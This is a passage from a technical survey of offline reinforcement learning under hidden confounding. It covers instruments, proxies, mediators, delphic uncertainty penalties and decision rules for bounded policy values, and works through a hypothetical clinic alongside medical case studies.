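A balance equation again determines ρ, but the instrument now identifies the weights that Kallus and Zhou could only bound. If the confounder persists, multiplying the weights along each trajectory still gives the right value in principle, but this requires infinitely long trajectories. Fu and colleagues assume a memoryless confounder so that finite trajectories are enough.

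### Pessimism after the bias has gone

The formulas hold exactly only with unlimited data. For a finite file, Fu and colleagues add pessimism in four steps:

1. Estimate Δ and Θ, and keep every candidate that fits the records nearly as well as the best one.
2. For each policy, keep every value function that nearly satisfies the weighted Bellman equation under one of those candidates.
3. Score the policy by the lowest value in the resulting confidence set.
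4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The second step uses another function, the critic, to measure how badly a proposed value function violates the equation. It does this by finding a pattern of states in which the violations do not cancel out.

With N trajectories of T decisions each, the chosen policy's value is below that of the best policy in its class by at most order log(NT)/√(NT). Quadrupling the data roughly halves this bound, whether the extra data comes from more trajectories or longer ones, as long as the starting state soon has little effect on later states.

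The value-function version needs data that cover only the best policy, but its family of functions must include the true value function of every policy. The density-ratio version needs data that cover every policy, but its functions need to represent the value of only the best one. Fu and colleagues also combine the two in a doubly robust version, which works if either set of conditions holds.

Their method needs compliance to exceed some minimum for every action in every state, which is impossible for an action that the behaviour policy never takes. The data must therefore cover every action, although they write that covering every value of the instrument is enough.

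The worst case in these steps is statistical pessimism, not a causal bound. The confidence set contains functions that the data do not yet distinguish, and for a policy that the data cover, the range of values shrinks to a point as the dataset grows. The set does not account for the possibility that the instrument is invalid. The instrument has to remove the confounding bias first, and pessimism then accounts for sampling error and gaps in coverage.

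If the instrument is invalid, the set shrinks around a wrong value. Suppose the clinic's first team also nurses its patients better, which raises their recovery rate by 0.05 with or without treatment. The calculation now gives 0.61 for "treat everybody" and 0.54 for "treat nobody", so the harmful treatment appears to raise the recovery rate by 0.07. With 10,000 patients per team, a 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 0.02 to 0.11, which excludes the true value of −0.1, and adding patients would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

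### A simulated kidney clinic

Fu and colleagues tested the value-function version on simulated patients after a kidney transplant. The state is the level of creatinine in the blood, a marker of kidney function. The instrument is the prescribed dose of tacrolimus, a drug that stops the body from rejecting the kidney, and the action is the drug's concentration in the blood. The dose and the concentration each have three levels, which can differ because patients skip doses or respond differently to the drug. The hidden confounder stands for influences such as the quality of care.

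Fu and colleagues learned policies from 1,000 trajectories of 100 visits each, with and without the instrument and with and without pessimism, and repeated the experiment 25 times. With the instrument, both methods found better policies than the behaviour policy, and the pessimistic one earned higher and more stable rewards. Without the instrument, the learned policies did not match the behaviour policy, even with pessimism.

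The pattern matches the theory, but the test was easy. Fu and colleagues supplied the true Δ and Θ instead of estimating them. For pessimism, they added random noise to the rewards ten times and used the lowest of the ten values, which is simpler than the confidence set in the proofs. The simulated compliance is 0.7 for every dose and does not depend on the hidden variable, so the instrument is strong and valid. In a real hospital, physicians might base the prescription partly on something they notice but do not record, which would confound the prescribed dose too.

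### Weak instruments

An instrument is weak if it hardly changes the action. With 1,000 patients per team and treatment rates that differ by 30 percentage points, the standard error of the treatment's estimated effect is about 0.08. If the rates differed by 5 points, the standard error would be about six times as large, and the clinic would need about 36 times as many patients to bring it back to 0.08.

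A weaker instrument also magnifies the bias from any flaw in it. In the original clinic, the nursing advantage of 0.05 shifts the estimated effect by 0.05/0.30 = 0.17. With the weaker instrument, the same advantage would shift it by 0.05/0.05 = 1, which is as large as the difference between a drug that does nothing and one that cures everyone.

In Fu and colleagues' guarantee, the limit on the shortfall grows with the inverse square of the smallest compliance. Halving the compliance therefore quadruples the limit, and offsetting this takes about 16 times as much data. An advantage of the method is that compliance, unlike the true Λ, can be measured from the data, so an analyst can find out that an instrument is too weak before using it. Fu and colleagues also consider it more plausible for data to cover every recommendation than every action.

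### Two imperfect tests of severity

Proxies can make the value identifiable when there is no instrument. Suppose the clinic's file does not record teams but contains two tests for severe disease, one from a month before the visit and one from the same day. Each test is positive for 80% of severe and 20% of mild patients, and their errors are independent. The clinicians judge severity without using the tests.

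Comparing patients with the same result on one test reduces the bias but does not remove it, because the test is often wrong. For "treat everybody", it gives 0.63, compared with a nominal estimate of 0.68 and a true rate of 0.5. Using both tests gives the exact answer:

| Group | Same-day test positive | Recovery rate with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, earlier test negative | 23.5% | 76.5% |
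| Treated, earlier test positive | 50% | 50% |
| All patients | 50% | To be found |

In both treated groups, the recovery rate equals 1 minus the share of positive same-day tests. The same rule holds for any mix of mild and severe patients. Half of all patients have a positive same-day test, so the recovery rate under "treat everybody" is 0.5.

The rule is a bridge function, which turns an outcome-side proxy (the same-day test) into a prediction of the outcome that is right on average for each value of the confounder (severity). The action-side proxy (the earlier test) splits patients into groups with different mixes of severity, and an analyst can use these groups to find the rule without observing severity. The treatment must not affect the same-day test, and given severity and treatment, the earlier test must be unrelated to both the same-day test and recovery.

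*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports a sequential test of this idea by Bennett and Kallus in a sepsis simulator. The simulated physician knows whether a patient has diabetes, but the patient's file records it only partly. Bennett and Kallus used earlier clinical observations as action-side proxies and current ones as outcome-side proxies. The proxy method ranked policies correctly in 82% to 100% of test cases in which ordinary estimates failed. The survey also cites work from 2025 that uses past human or AI decisions as clues to the hidden state.

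### Proxies and pessimism over many decisions

Lu and colleagues combine proxies with pessimism in an algorithm called P3O (proxy variable pessimistic policy optimisation). The behaviour policy has access to the true state of the environment at every step, but the dataset contains only noisy observations of it. The hidden state carries over from step to step, so P3O does not assume a memoryless confounder.

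The observations themselves serve as proxies. For a target policy that uses only the current observation O, the outcome-side proxy W is O and the action-side proxy Z is the previous observation. If the policy also uses the last k steps, Z has to come from before those steps. If it uses the full history, Z is a single observation made before the first decision. Such an old observation may carry little information about the state many steps later, so the proxies can be weak when the policy uses a long history.

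The bridge functions b_h(a, w) play the part of action values. P3O solves for them backwards from the last step:

E[ b_h(A, W) | A, Z ] = E[ π(A | O) · ( Y + γ Σ_a′ b_{h+1}(a′, W′) ) | A, Z ]

W′ is the outcome-side proxy at the next step. Every variable in the equation is in the data file. The policy's value is the average of Σ_a b_1(a, W) at the first step. In the one-decision clinic, the bridge function for the "treat everybody" policy is 1 for a treated patient with a negative same-day test and 0 otherwise.

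With finite data, many bridge functions nearly satisfy the equation. P3O therefore builds a confidence region of sequences of bridge functions, b_1 to b_H. A sequence belongs to the region if, at every step, b_h fits the records nearly as well as the best possible function given the sequence's own b_{h+1}. A pessimistic b_5 must therefore come with a b_4 that is consistent with it. P3O scores each policy by the lowest value in its region and chooses the policy with the highest score.

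For n trajectories, the chosen policy's shortfall is of order 1/√n. The data need to cover only the best policy, which Lu and colleagues call partial coverage. If the functions are linear in d features, the upper bound on the shortfall is proportional to √(H³d/n), where H is the number of decisions per trajectory, so doubling H requires about eight times as many trajectories to keep the same bound. The paper has no experiments.

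### The completeness condition and unstable estimates

Proxies must reflect everything about the confounder that matters. If the clinic's patients had three levels of severity, a test with only two results could not generally separate them. Lu and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the case where the number of states is finite and policies have no memory. The probabilities of the current observation in each hidden state must form a matrix whose rank equals the number of hidden states, and the probabilities of the previous observation in each hidden state must do the same. This condition requires at least as many possible observations as hidden states.

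The general version of this requirement is called completeness. For the action-side proxy, it means that only the zero function of the hidden state averages to zero for every value of the recorded variables. An analyst cannot check this directly because the file does not contain the hidden state. Lu and colleagues make the weaker assumption that suitable bridge functions exist, which can be true even where completeness fails. But one of their two kinds of bridge function is defined by its average in each hidden state, so an analyst cannot confirm from the file that it exists either.

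Even when completeness holds, estimation can be unstable. Suppose each of the clinic's tests is positive for 55% of severe and 45% of mild patients. In the two treated groups, 46.7% and 47.3% of same-day tests are now positive, so the analyst must fit a line through two almost identical points. The correct bridge function takes the values 3.5 and −2.5, even though it is used to predict a probability. An error of one percentage point in the overall share of positive tests changes the answer by 0.06, even if the line is exactly right.

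Defenders of the method have several replies. Lu and colleagues penalise large values of the critic to control estimation error. Fu and colleagues, whose instrument method has a similar structure, replace the search over a confidence set with a penalty that ordinary gradient methods can handle. Bridge functions need not be unique, because any valid one gives the same policy value. These replies address computation and sampling error, but they do not help if a proxy is invalid.

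### Continuous actions

Li, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* that P3O and similar work still lack practical algorithms, and that most methods allow only a few discrete actions. They propose an algorithm for continuous actions, such as a dose. In their setting, the behaviour policy depends on both recorded and hidden parts of the state. The action-side proxy is the previous observation and action, and the outcome-side proxy is another recorded variable that the action does not affect.

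Training a value function against a critic can be unstable, so the algorithm uses a family of smooth functions (a reproducing kernel Hilbert space) for which the best critic has an exact formula. This reduces the training to a single minimisation. The algorithm then improves the policy by following the gradient of its estimated value.

The method was compared with conservative Q-learning (CQL) in a simulation with one hidden and one observed variable. The table gives the learned policies' average values over 50 runs.

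| Method | 25 trajectories of 25 steps | 100 trajectories of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy method | 1.71 | 1.77 |
| CQL with the proxy as part of the state | 1.41 | 1.29 |
| CQL without the proxy | 0.44 | 0.36 |

This tests CQL on confounded data more directly than the robot tasks in which a second learner could practise. CQL did not improve with eight times as much data, which is what we would expect if its main error were bias. But some of the gap may come from the noisy observations. We can't rule this out because the comparison has no version in which the behaviour policy ignored the hidden variable.

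Li and colleagues do not use pessimism, and their proofs require data that cover all states and actions. They name poor coverage as a problem for future work, particularly in medicine, where samples are small.

Li and colleagues also applied the method to 809 couples in the German Family Panel, a survey with 14 rounds of interviews. The reward is the couple's satisfaction with the relationship, and the action is how often they share private feelings. The learned policy recommends more sharing for committed couples with few conflicts and less for uncommitted couples with many. The researchers estimated the policy's value with their own method, so the result depends on the proxies, which include housing, income and the division of labour at home. Talking more openly could easily change how a couple divides labour, which would make that proxy invalid.

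### A mediator that carries the whole effect

Suppose the clinic's treatment affects recovery only by lowering blood pressure. Pressure falls in 75% of treated and 25% of untreated patients, regardless of severity. The recovery rates are as follows.

| | Pressure fell | Pressure did not fall |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Untreated | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Average of the two rows | 0.45 | 0.65 |

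Within each row, the mix of severity is the same whether or not pressure fell, so the difference of 0.2 is the true effect of the fall. Half of all patients were treated, so the last row is the simple average of the other two. Under "treat everybody", pressure would fall in 75% of patients, and the recovery rate would be 0.75 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.65 = 0.5. The same calculation for "treat nobody" gives 0.6.

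This is Pearl's front-door formula. For a mediator M and next state S′, it becomes

P(s′ | s, do(a)) = Σ_m P(m | s, a) Σ_a′ P(a′ | s) · P(s′ | s, m, a′)

The formula fails if the action affects the outcome other than through the mediator, or if the confounder also influences the mediator. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* suggests applying it to health apps, where a prompt might affect users' levels of the stress hormone cortisol by changing whether they take a supplement. If the prompt also reminded them to sleep, it would affect cortisol in another way, and the formula would fail.

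A learner can apply pessimism when a mediator identifies the value, just as it can with an instrument. The survey describes 2024 work by Shi and colleagues that uses mediators to compute confidence intervals for policy values in confounded decision processes. A learner could rank policies by the lower ends of such intervals, as long as the intervals hold for all candidate policies at once. In the front-door formula, the chosen action a appears only in P(m | s, a), so records of a rarely tried action are needed mainly to estimate its effect on the mediator. A learner could concentrate its pessimism on that probability. For learners that can still experiment, Fu and colleagues cite a 2021 method by Wang, Yang and Wang that uses the same formula with optimism instead.

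## Penalties learned from models that fit the data equally well

An analyst with no instrument, proxy or mediator can still train several models that fit the same records equally well but assume different hidden confounders. If their estimates of an action's value differ, the learner can penalize that action. Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2024) developed such a penalty for neural networks in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*. The penalty helped in their experiments, but it is not a causal bound, and there is little reason to think the trained models cover the whole identified set.

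### Three sources of uncertainty

Pace and colleagues define a compatible world as a complete account of how the records arose. It specifies the distribution of a hidden variable U, which stays fixed during an episode, and how U affects the starting state, actions, rewards and transitions. Each possible episode's probability, averaged over U, must equal its probability in the data. The coin-toss clinic and the hidden-severity clinic are two compatible worlds for the same file.

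Delphic uncertainty is the variation in a policy's value across compatible worlds. If w is a world and θ stands for the parameters of the value function within it, the total variance of an estimated value Q has three parts:

Var(Q) = E_w E_θ[ Var(Q | θ, w) ] + E_w[ Var_θ( E[Q | θ, w] ) ] + Var_w( E[Q | w] )

The first part comes from randomness in the outcomes (aleatoric uncertainty), the second comes from limited data (epistemic uncertainty), and the third is delphic. Suppose an analyst gives the two clinics equal weight. Treating everyone has a value of 0.68 in one clinic and 0.5 in the other. Each value is 0.09 from their average, so the delphic part is 0.09² = 0.0081.

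| Variance of the outcome of treatment | 100 treated patients | 10,000 treated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness in outcomes | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Limited data | about 0.002 | about 0.00002 |
| Delphic | 0.0081 | 0.0081 |

### From disagreement to a penalty

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Train several world models on the same records. Each model infers a distribution for U from a recorded episode, then uses U and the state to predict the recorded action and the return that followed.
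2. Make the models differ by giving U between 1 and 16 dimensions and varying its prior, the distribution assumed before seeing the data.
3. Calculate the current policy's action values in each model.
4. Take the variance of these values across the models, u(s, a).
5. Train conservative Q-learning (CQL) as usual, but subtract c · u(s, a) from each target. The constant c sets the strength of the penalty.

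The first step trains each model by variational inference, which rewards the model for giving the recorded actions and returns a high probability and penalises it if the distribution inferred for U is far from the prior. Pace and colleagues used 10 models for a simulation and 15 for hospital records, because adding more hardly changed the average uncertainty.

The published formula for the third step wrongly weights Q(s, a, U) by π(a | s) / π_b(a | s, U) when averaging over U, even though the action is already fixed. For "treat everybody" in the coin-toss clinic, this gives a recovery rate of 0.68 / 0.5 = 1.36, which is impossible. Dividing by π_b also exaggerates disagreement about rare actions, so the penalty may partly reflect how rare an action is. Pace and colleagues mention promising results with an unweighted average over the prior, which would be correct for a single decision.

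To choose c, they tried four values from 0.001 to 1 and kept the policy that scored best in an off-policy evaluation on held-out records. This is hard to do well in practice, because an evaluation that ignores confounding repeats the bias, and one that uses the hidden variable needs information a real analyst doesn't have.

### Results on simulated sepsis

The first large test used the sepsis simulator with diabetes as the hidden variable. One patient in five was diabetic. The simulated doctors knew which patients were diabetic and followed the best policy for each group, except that they took a random action 10% of the time. Pace and colleagues measured confounding by the largest ratio between an action's probabilities under two values of the hidden variable. This ratio is 4 in the clinic, where Rosenbaum's Γ, a ratio of odds, is 16.

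Delphic uncertainty rose with this ratio and did not fall with more data. It was highest for vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), the only treatment in the simulator whose effect is confounded by diabetes. The table gives average returns over ten runs at a ratio of 46, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Return |
|---|---|
| Learner that practises in the simulator | 67.8 |
| CQL with the delphic penalty | 54.9 |
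| CQL giving less weight to uncertain records | 44.7 |
| Behaviour cloning | 38.5 |
| Delphic penalty, only worlds with a ratio of at most 46 | 32.7 |
| CQL | 31.1 |
| CQL avoiding actions above an uncertainty threshold | 24.6 |
| CQL using the lowest value across worlds | 18.1 |

The penalty performs much better than CQL. It also performs better than behaviour cloning, which the tests of Causal-DQN did not include. The version that uses the lowest value across the worlds is closest to a causal bound, and it performed worst. Pace and colleagues consider it too pessimistic.

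The fifth row raises doubts about why the penalty works. Only two of the ten trained worlds stayed within the true limit on confounding, and discarding the other eight removed nearly all of the improvement. Pace and colleagues suggest that two models may be too few to estimate a variance. But the result is also consistent with the penalty being useful regularisation that depends little on an accurate picture of the possible worlds.

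### Intensive-care records and six clinicians

The second test used HiRID, a public dataset of more than 33,000 intensive-care stays in Bern. The learner chose each hour whether to give fluids and vasopressors, and earned rewards for keeping patients out of circulatory failure. Pace and colleagues created confounding by deleting up to 14 recorded variables, such as age and diagnoses, then restored them to estimate each learned policy's value. The estimates below have 95% confidence intervals of roughly ±1.

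| Deleted variables | Largest probability ratio | Behaviour cloning | CQL | Delphic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 65.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Surgical status | 3.2 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 66.8 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 29 | 61.8 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| Age | 48 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| All 14 | about 200 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |

The penalty helps when the deleted variables strongly influenced treatment and makes little difference otherwise. The gains over CQL are 2 to 6 points in the last three rows, much smaller than in the simulator. They also concern only the confounding the experimenters added. Pace and colleagues acknowledge that anything the Bern doctors noticed but never recorded biases the evaluation as well.

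The penalised policy did not achieve these gains by imitating the doctors. With all 14 variables deleted, it differed from their choices in 35% of cases, compared with 33% for CQL and 20% for behaviour cloning. It differed most for severely ill patients, for whom it chose less fluid and fewer vasopressors than the doctors did. One clinician said that missing information about a patient would probably lead to more conservative treatment.

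Six clinicians also compared treatments for 45 synthetic patients without knowing which algorithm had proposed each treatment. With all 14 variables deleted, they preferred the penalised policy to behaviour cloning about 58% of the time, and CQL to behaviour cloning about 41% of the time. With nothing deleted, they preferred behaviour cloning to both. This evidence is weak because the 45 cases were spread over five levels of missing information, the clinicians agreed with one another only 66% of the time, and they judged expected outcomes rather than real ones.

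### Do the trained models cover the identified set?

The penalty can protect a learner only if the models' predictions differ wherever the data do not determine the value. Suppose every model trained on the clinic's file converges to the coin-toss world. They all predict a recovery rate of 0.68 under treatment, so their predictions do not differ and the penalty is zero. This happens even if the file came from the hidden-severity clinic, where the true rate is 0.5.

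Training does not rule this out. Both worlds fit the file perfectly, so they score the same in an idealised version of the training that weights all the terms equally. A heavier penalty for departing from the prior favours the coin-toss world, where a patient's record contains no information about U. A lighter one favours worlds with strong confounding. The models' position within the identified set then depends on the weight of this penalty rather than on the data.

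Pace and colleagues expect all the models to return similar values when there is no confounding, but for a single decision this cannot be right if the models cover the identified set. The coin-toss clinic and the hidden-severity clinic have the same file, so if the models return similar values for the first, they must also do so for the second. Long episodes are different, because a persistent confounder such as diabetes leaves traces in the records. The rise in delphic uncertainty in the sepsis simulator may therefore reflect real information about the confounding.

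Their own single-decision experiment shows the problem. It has three actions, each chosen a third of the time, and 5,000 records. The last column shows the results of applying Manski's bounds for rewards between 0 and 1.

| Action | Average recorded reward | True value | Models' estimate and spread | Identified set without assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.46 ± 0.29 | 0.20 to 0.87 |
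| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.53 ± 0.02 | 0.17 to 0.83 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.59 ± 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.87 |

The penalised learner picks the second action, which is the best one. But the data leave that action's value as uncertain as the others', while the models' spread is about 14 times smaller. The smaller spread must come from the models or their training. The same records could also arise if the second action were worth 0.17, and the learner would have no warning of this.

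More models might not help, since models trained the same way can all miss the same worlds. Pace and colleagues say the best way to approximate the set of compatible worlds is still an open question.

### Training one network on many synthetic worlds

Bellot and Dhir train one network on synthetic data before the real data arrive, instead of searching for compatible causal models afterwards. They generate random causal models, draw records from each and calculate the true answer to a causal question. The network learns to predict the answer from the records by giving a probability to each of 50 ranges between 0 and 1. Many of the causal models produce nearly the same records but have different answers. Training heavily penalises the network for giving the true answer almost no probability, so it learns to spread its prediction over all of these answers.

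This works only if the synthetic worlds are diverse enough. Bellot and Dhir prove that their generator gives some probability to the neighbourhood of every causal model with a fixed, finite set of discrete recorded variables. With enough data and a perfectly trained network, the range of predicted values converges to the identified set. In tests on two binary variables, coverage was 99% to 100%. With 400 records, the average interval was about a quarter wider than the sharp intervals. The network took 25 milliseconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for a conventional sampling method.

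With an instrument as a third variable, coverage rose from 90% with 10 records to 98.5% with 400. The test problems are very small, and none involves a sequence of decisions. The number of response types grows quickly with the number of causes, and an outcome with five binary causes has 2³², or over four billion.

Reading an interval off the network also requires choosing how much of the predicted probability it should contain. The network gives every range at least a tiny probability, so an interval containing all the probability would run from 0 to 1. A 95% interval cuts off the ends of the identified set, even with unlimited data. If the predictions for "treat everybody" were spread evenly from 0.34 to 0.84, the middle 95% would run from about 0.35 to 0.83. Bellot and Dhir state that such intervals cover the whole set with 95% probability as the data grow, but that result applies to intervals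 built for the set rather than for a single value within it.

*IV-ICL* (Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence on how the training method affects coverage. It compares two ways of estimating treatment effects with an instrument: a network trained on synthetic worlds, and a Bayesian model fitted to each dataset by variational inference. Variational inference penalises an approximation much more for including impossible values than for missing possible ones, so the approximation can cover only one part of the identified set.

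This happened on synthetic data, where the variational intervals never contained the whole identified set in ten runs. Their average width was 0.17, compared with 0.61 for the network's intervals, which always contained the set. On data adapted from a randomised trial of job training, the variational intervals contained the trial's estimated effect in 25% of runs, and the network's intervals contained it in all runs. The two methods also used different priors, so the training objective may not explain the whole difference. This evidence is also indirect for the delphic penalty, because its ensemble uses variational inference within each world, not over the set of worlds.

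Even the network may miss part of the identified set. In a test based on a trial of class sizes, where treatment and a weak instrument had a correlation of about 0.29, methods that estimate the known formulas for the bounds gave intervals with widths from 0.66 to 0.82. These are similar to the width of 0.7 in the clinic with two teams, whose treatment rates differ by 0.3. The network's interval had a width of only 0.23. The network probably left out much of the identified set and kept a part that happened to contain the true effect. Balazadeh and colleagues count the narrower interval as an advantage because it always contained the trial's estimate. They note that real data may differ from the synthetic worlds, and the interval is then not guaranteed to be valid.

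### Why a variance is not a lower bound

The variance across compatible worlds depends on the weight given to each, and the data cannot determine those weights. Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* that data can determine the ends of the identified set, but the distribution between them comes entirely from the prior. If an analyst gives the coin-toss clinic a weight of 99% and the hidden-severity clinic 1%, the delphic variance falls from 0.0081 to 0.0003, but the lowest value across the two worlds stays at 0.5.

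The size of the penalty is also arbitrary. In the clinic, the variance for treatment cannot exceed 0.0625, even if half of the worlds lie at each end of the identified set. With c = 1, the largest value in Pace and colleagues' tuning, the penalised value is at least 0.68 − 0.0625 = 0.62, well above the true rate of 0.5. A larger c could make the penalised value a valid lower bound, but the analyst would have to know how large. The penalty's size relative to the value depends on the units too. If the clinic counts recoveries per 100 patients, values become 100 times larger and variances 10,000 times larger.

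A variance penalty also penalises an action for values above its average. Suppose one action is worth 0.5 or 0.9 in two equally weighted worlds, and another is worth 0.45 in both. The first action is better in both worlds, so its lower bound is also higher. But its average is 0.7 and its variance is 0.04, so at c = 10 its penalised value is 0.7 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.3. This is below the second action's 0.45, so the learner chooses the second.

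Pace and colleagues write that their method inherits the guarantees of earlier pessimistic algorithms. Those guarantees require a penalty at least as large as the error. Their penalty is a variance over an unknown part of the identified set, so it may be smaller than the error. The support for it comes from experiments, where it gave a much higher average return than using the worst case over the same worlds.

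Javurek and colleagues instead train a network to predict the lower and upper bounds from a dataset and a limit on the confounder such as Λ. They calculate the correct bounds for 10,000 synthetic datasets and use them as training targets. On new synthetic datasets, the network's 90% intervals contained the true lower bound 89.5% of the time and the true upper bound 90.3% of the time. A cautious learner could use the low end of the interval for the lower bound, which would account for prediction error separately from confounding. The method currently handles only single decisions between two actions. For a sequence of decisions, the network would have to predict a worst case at every step of the robust Bellman equation, and any errors would carry back to earlier decisions.

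## Choosing a policy when its value is only bounded

Causal bounds give an interval for each policy's value, but somebody still has to pick one policy. If the intervals overlap, the data do not show which policy is best, so the choice depends on a decision rule. For the clinic with hidden severity, four common rules lead to three different choices, and none of them leads to treating nobody, even though that is the best simple policy.

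### Four rules for one clinic

At the clinic's true Λ of 4, the recovery rate is between 0.425 and 0.80 if the clinic treats everybody and between 0.263 and 0.638 if it treats nobody. The recovery rate under the clinicians' own treatment decisions, 0.55, is known exactly from the records.

The **highest worst-case value** rule picks the policy with the highest lower bound, which is the best value guaranteed whichever world is real. Here that means treating everybody, since 0.425 is higher than 0.263. The actual recovery rate would be 0.5, above the guaranteed minimum but below what the clinicians already achieve.

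**Smallest worst-case regret.** Regret is the difference between a policy's value and that of the best available policy in the same world, so a poor result does not count against a policy if every alternative would have done as badly. In the clinic, treating everybody could be better than treating nobody by up to 0.54 or worse by up to 0.21. If the clinic treats a share p of patients at random, its regret is at most 0.54 × (1 − p) in the worlds where treatment is better and 0.21 × p in those where it is worse. These two limits are equal at about p = 0.72, where the largest possible regret is 0.15 and the actual recovery rate would be 0.53. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives the worst-case regret for policies that treat different kinds of patients differently, again using only the upper and lower limits on the treatment's effect.

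**One rule is to act only if the intervals do not overlap.** This resembles a significance test because it recommends an action only if the action is better in every world the bounds allow. At Λ = 4 the intervals overlap, so the rule recommends nothing and the clinicians continue to choose the treatment.

One rule is to **change policy only if the lower bound exceeds the value of current practice**. The best lower bound is 0.425, below the 0.55 of current practice, so the clinicians again keep their current practice.

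The coin-toss clinic would produce the same file, so each rule would make the same recommendation there. The table gives the recovery rates in both clinics.

| Rule | Recommendation at Λ = 4 | Hidden-severity clinic | Coin-toss clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-case value | Treat everybody | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | Treat 72% at random | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| No overlap | None, so no change | 0.55 | 0.55 |
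| Beat current practice | No change | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| For comparison | Treat nobody | 0.6 | 0.42 |

The last two rules protect the clinic only if the analyst chooses a large enough Λ. If Λ is below about 1.81, the intervals don't overlap, and both rules lead the clinic to treat everybody. This threshold is the ratio of the two recorded failure rates, 0.58 without treatment and 0.32 with it. At that Λ, the untreated patients could have failed as often with treatment as they did without it.

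Over several decisions, the policy with the highest worst-case value can still be worse than current practice, as a simulation by Bruns-Smith and Zhou shows. Each of the simulation's five decisions is a choice between a conservative, a moderate and an aggressive treatment. The aggressive treatment helps only when a hidden variable is favourable, and the recorded decision-maker often used it at those times, so it looks better in the data than it is. Ordinary fitted Q-iteration learned policies worth −2.34 on average. The robust version, which maximises the worst-case value, reached −1.86 at Λ = 3. Adding the previous state to the data improved this to −1.64, because that state gives a clue to the hidden variable. But the simulation's formulas imply that the recorded decision-maker's policy was worth about −1.1, and always choosing the moderate treatment is worth 0.

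### Improving on a baseline

*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018; extended version 2021) turned the comparison with current practice into a learning method for single decisions. The analyst specifies a baseline policy, usually the standard of care, and the method looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case loss relative to that baseline. Earlier work by Manski and by the economist Jörg Stoye measured regret against the best policy instead.

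The algorithm alternates between two steps. It finds the weights on the records, within the limits Λ sets, that make the current policy look worst compared with the baseline. It then adjusts the policy to do better under those weights. If no policy has a worst case at least as good as the baseline, it returns the baseline.

The comparison uses the same weights for both policies, so a world that is bad for both does not count against the new one. If the two policies treat some patients identically, those patients contribute nothing to the difference. With n records, Kallus and Zhou prove that, with high probability,

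true improvement ≥ estimated worst-case improvement − C/√n

where C depends on the range of outcomes, the flexibility of the policies and how rarely clinicians chose some actions. The baseline itself has an improvement of zero, so the learned policy should do no worse than the baseline once n is large. This requires Λ to be correct.

*Interval Estimation of Individual-Level Causal Effects Under Unobserved Confounding* (2018) derives the best policy of this kind when each patient's treatment effect has its own interval. The policy treats patients whose whole interval shows a benefit, does not treat those whose whole interval shows harm, and follows the baseline for everyone else.

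The recovery rate therefore depends on the choice of baseline. At Λ = 4, the method keeps the clinic's baseline whether that is to treat nobody or to treat everybody, because the data, which are the same in both cases, are too ambiguous to justify leaving either one. If the baseline is to treat nobody, 60% of patients recover, compared with 50% if it is to treat everybody.

### Hormone therapy

Kallus and Zhou tested the method on hormone replacement therapy, where confounding once misled doctors. The Women's Health Initiative, a large American programme, ran an observational study and a randomised trial in parallel. In the observational study, women who took hormones had 40% to 50% less coronary heart disease. In the trial, the disease was so much more common among women given hormones that the researchers stopped that part of the trial early. One likely reason for the difference is that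 women who chose hormones also tended to exercise and eat well.

Kallus and Zhou learned policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome was systolic blood pressure, minus an artificial bonus for treated women to represent relief from menopausal symptoms. The baseline policy was to treat nobody. The table shows how the learned policies changed the outcome in the trial for three sizes of bonus. Negative numbers are improvements.

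| Assumed Λ | Bonus 0.93 | Bonus 1.43 | Bonus 1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | +0.24 | −0.18 | −0.37 |
| 1.15 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.32 |
| 1.20 | −0.47 | +0.21 | −0.30 |
| 1.25 | −0.13 | +0.44 | +0.02 |
| 1.35 | +0.08 | +0.45 | +0.03 |
| 7.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a bonus of 0.93, the results followed the pattern Kallus and Zhou hoped for. Policies that ignored confounding did harm, a moderate Λ gave an improvement, though only between about 1.15 and 1.25, and a large Λ led back to the baseline. With a bonus of 1.43, a Λ of 1.20 or more made the outcome worse than treating nobody, until Λ was large enough to return the policy to the baseline. A slightly larger bonus of 1.50 gave quite different results, which suggests that noise explains part of the pattern.

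The harm does not contradict the guarantee, which holds only if Λ is correct and only for the population in the observational study. The women in the trial may have differed from that population. Still, a policy designed to be safe can be worse than the baseline in a real trial.

To choose Λ, Kallus and Zhou looked at how much each recorded variable changed the odds of treatment. Apart from age and a few others, the variables changed the odds by factors between about 0.8 and 1.2. They also suggest plotting each learned policy's worst-case loss for values of Λ other than the one used in training. The plot shows how quickly a policy becomes unsafe if the confounding is stronger than assumed, and how much benefit a cautious policy loses if the confounding is weaker.

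### A formula for the worst case

Hess and colleagues maximise the worst-case value itself. They have a formula for their sharp bound, so they avoid the search for the worst weights that Kallus and Zhou's algorithm has to repeat whenever the policy changes. The weights found by that search depend on one cutoff in a sorted list of all the records, so a small error in an estimated action probability can move the cutoff and change many patients' weights.

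The method also corrects the bound for errors in the estimated action probabilities and outcome tails. The resulting estimator is efficient, meaning that no comparable estimator has a lower variance in large samples.

In a simulation with one recorded feature and a treatment that clinicians either give or withhold, Hess and colleagues gave both robust methods the true Λ. The table shows the average improvement over assigning treatment at random. The standard method combines regression with weighting and ignores confounding.

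| True Λ | Standard method | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
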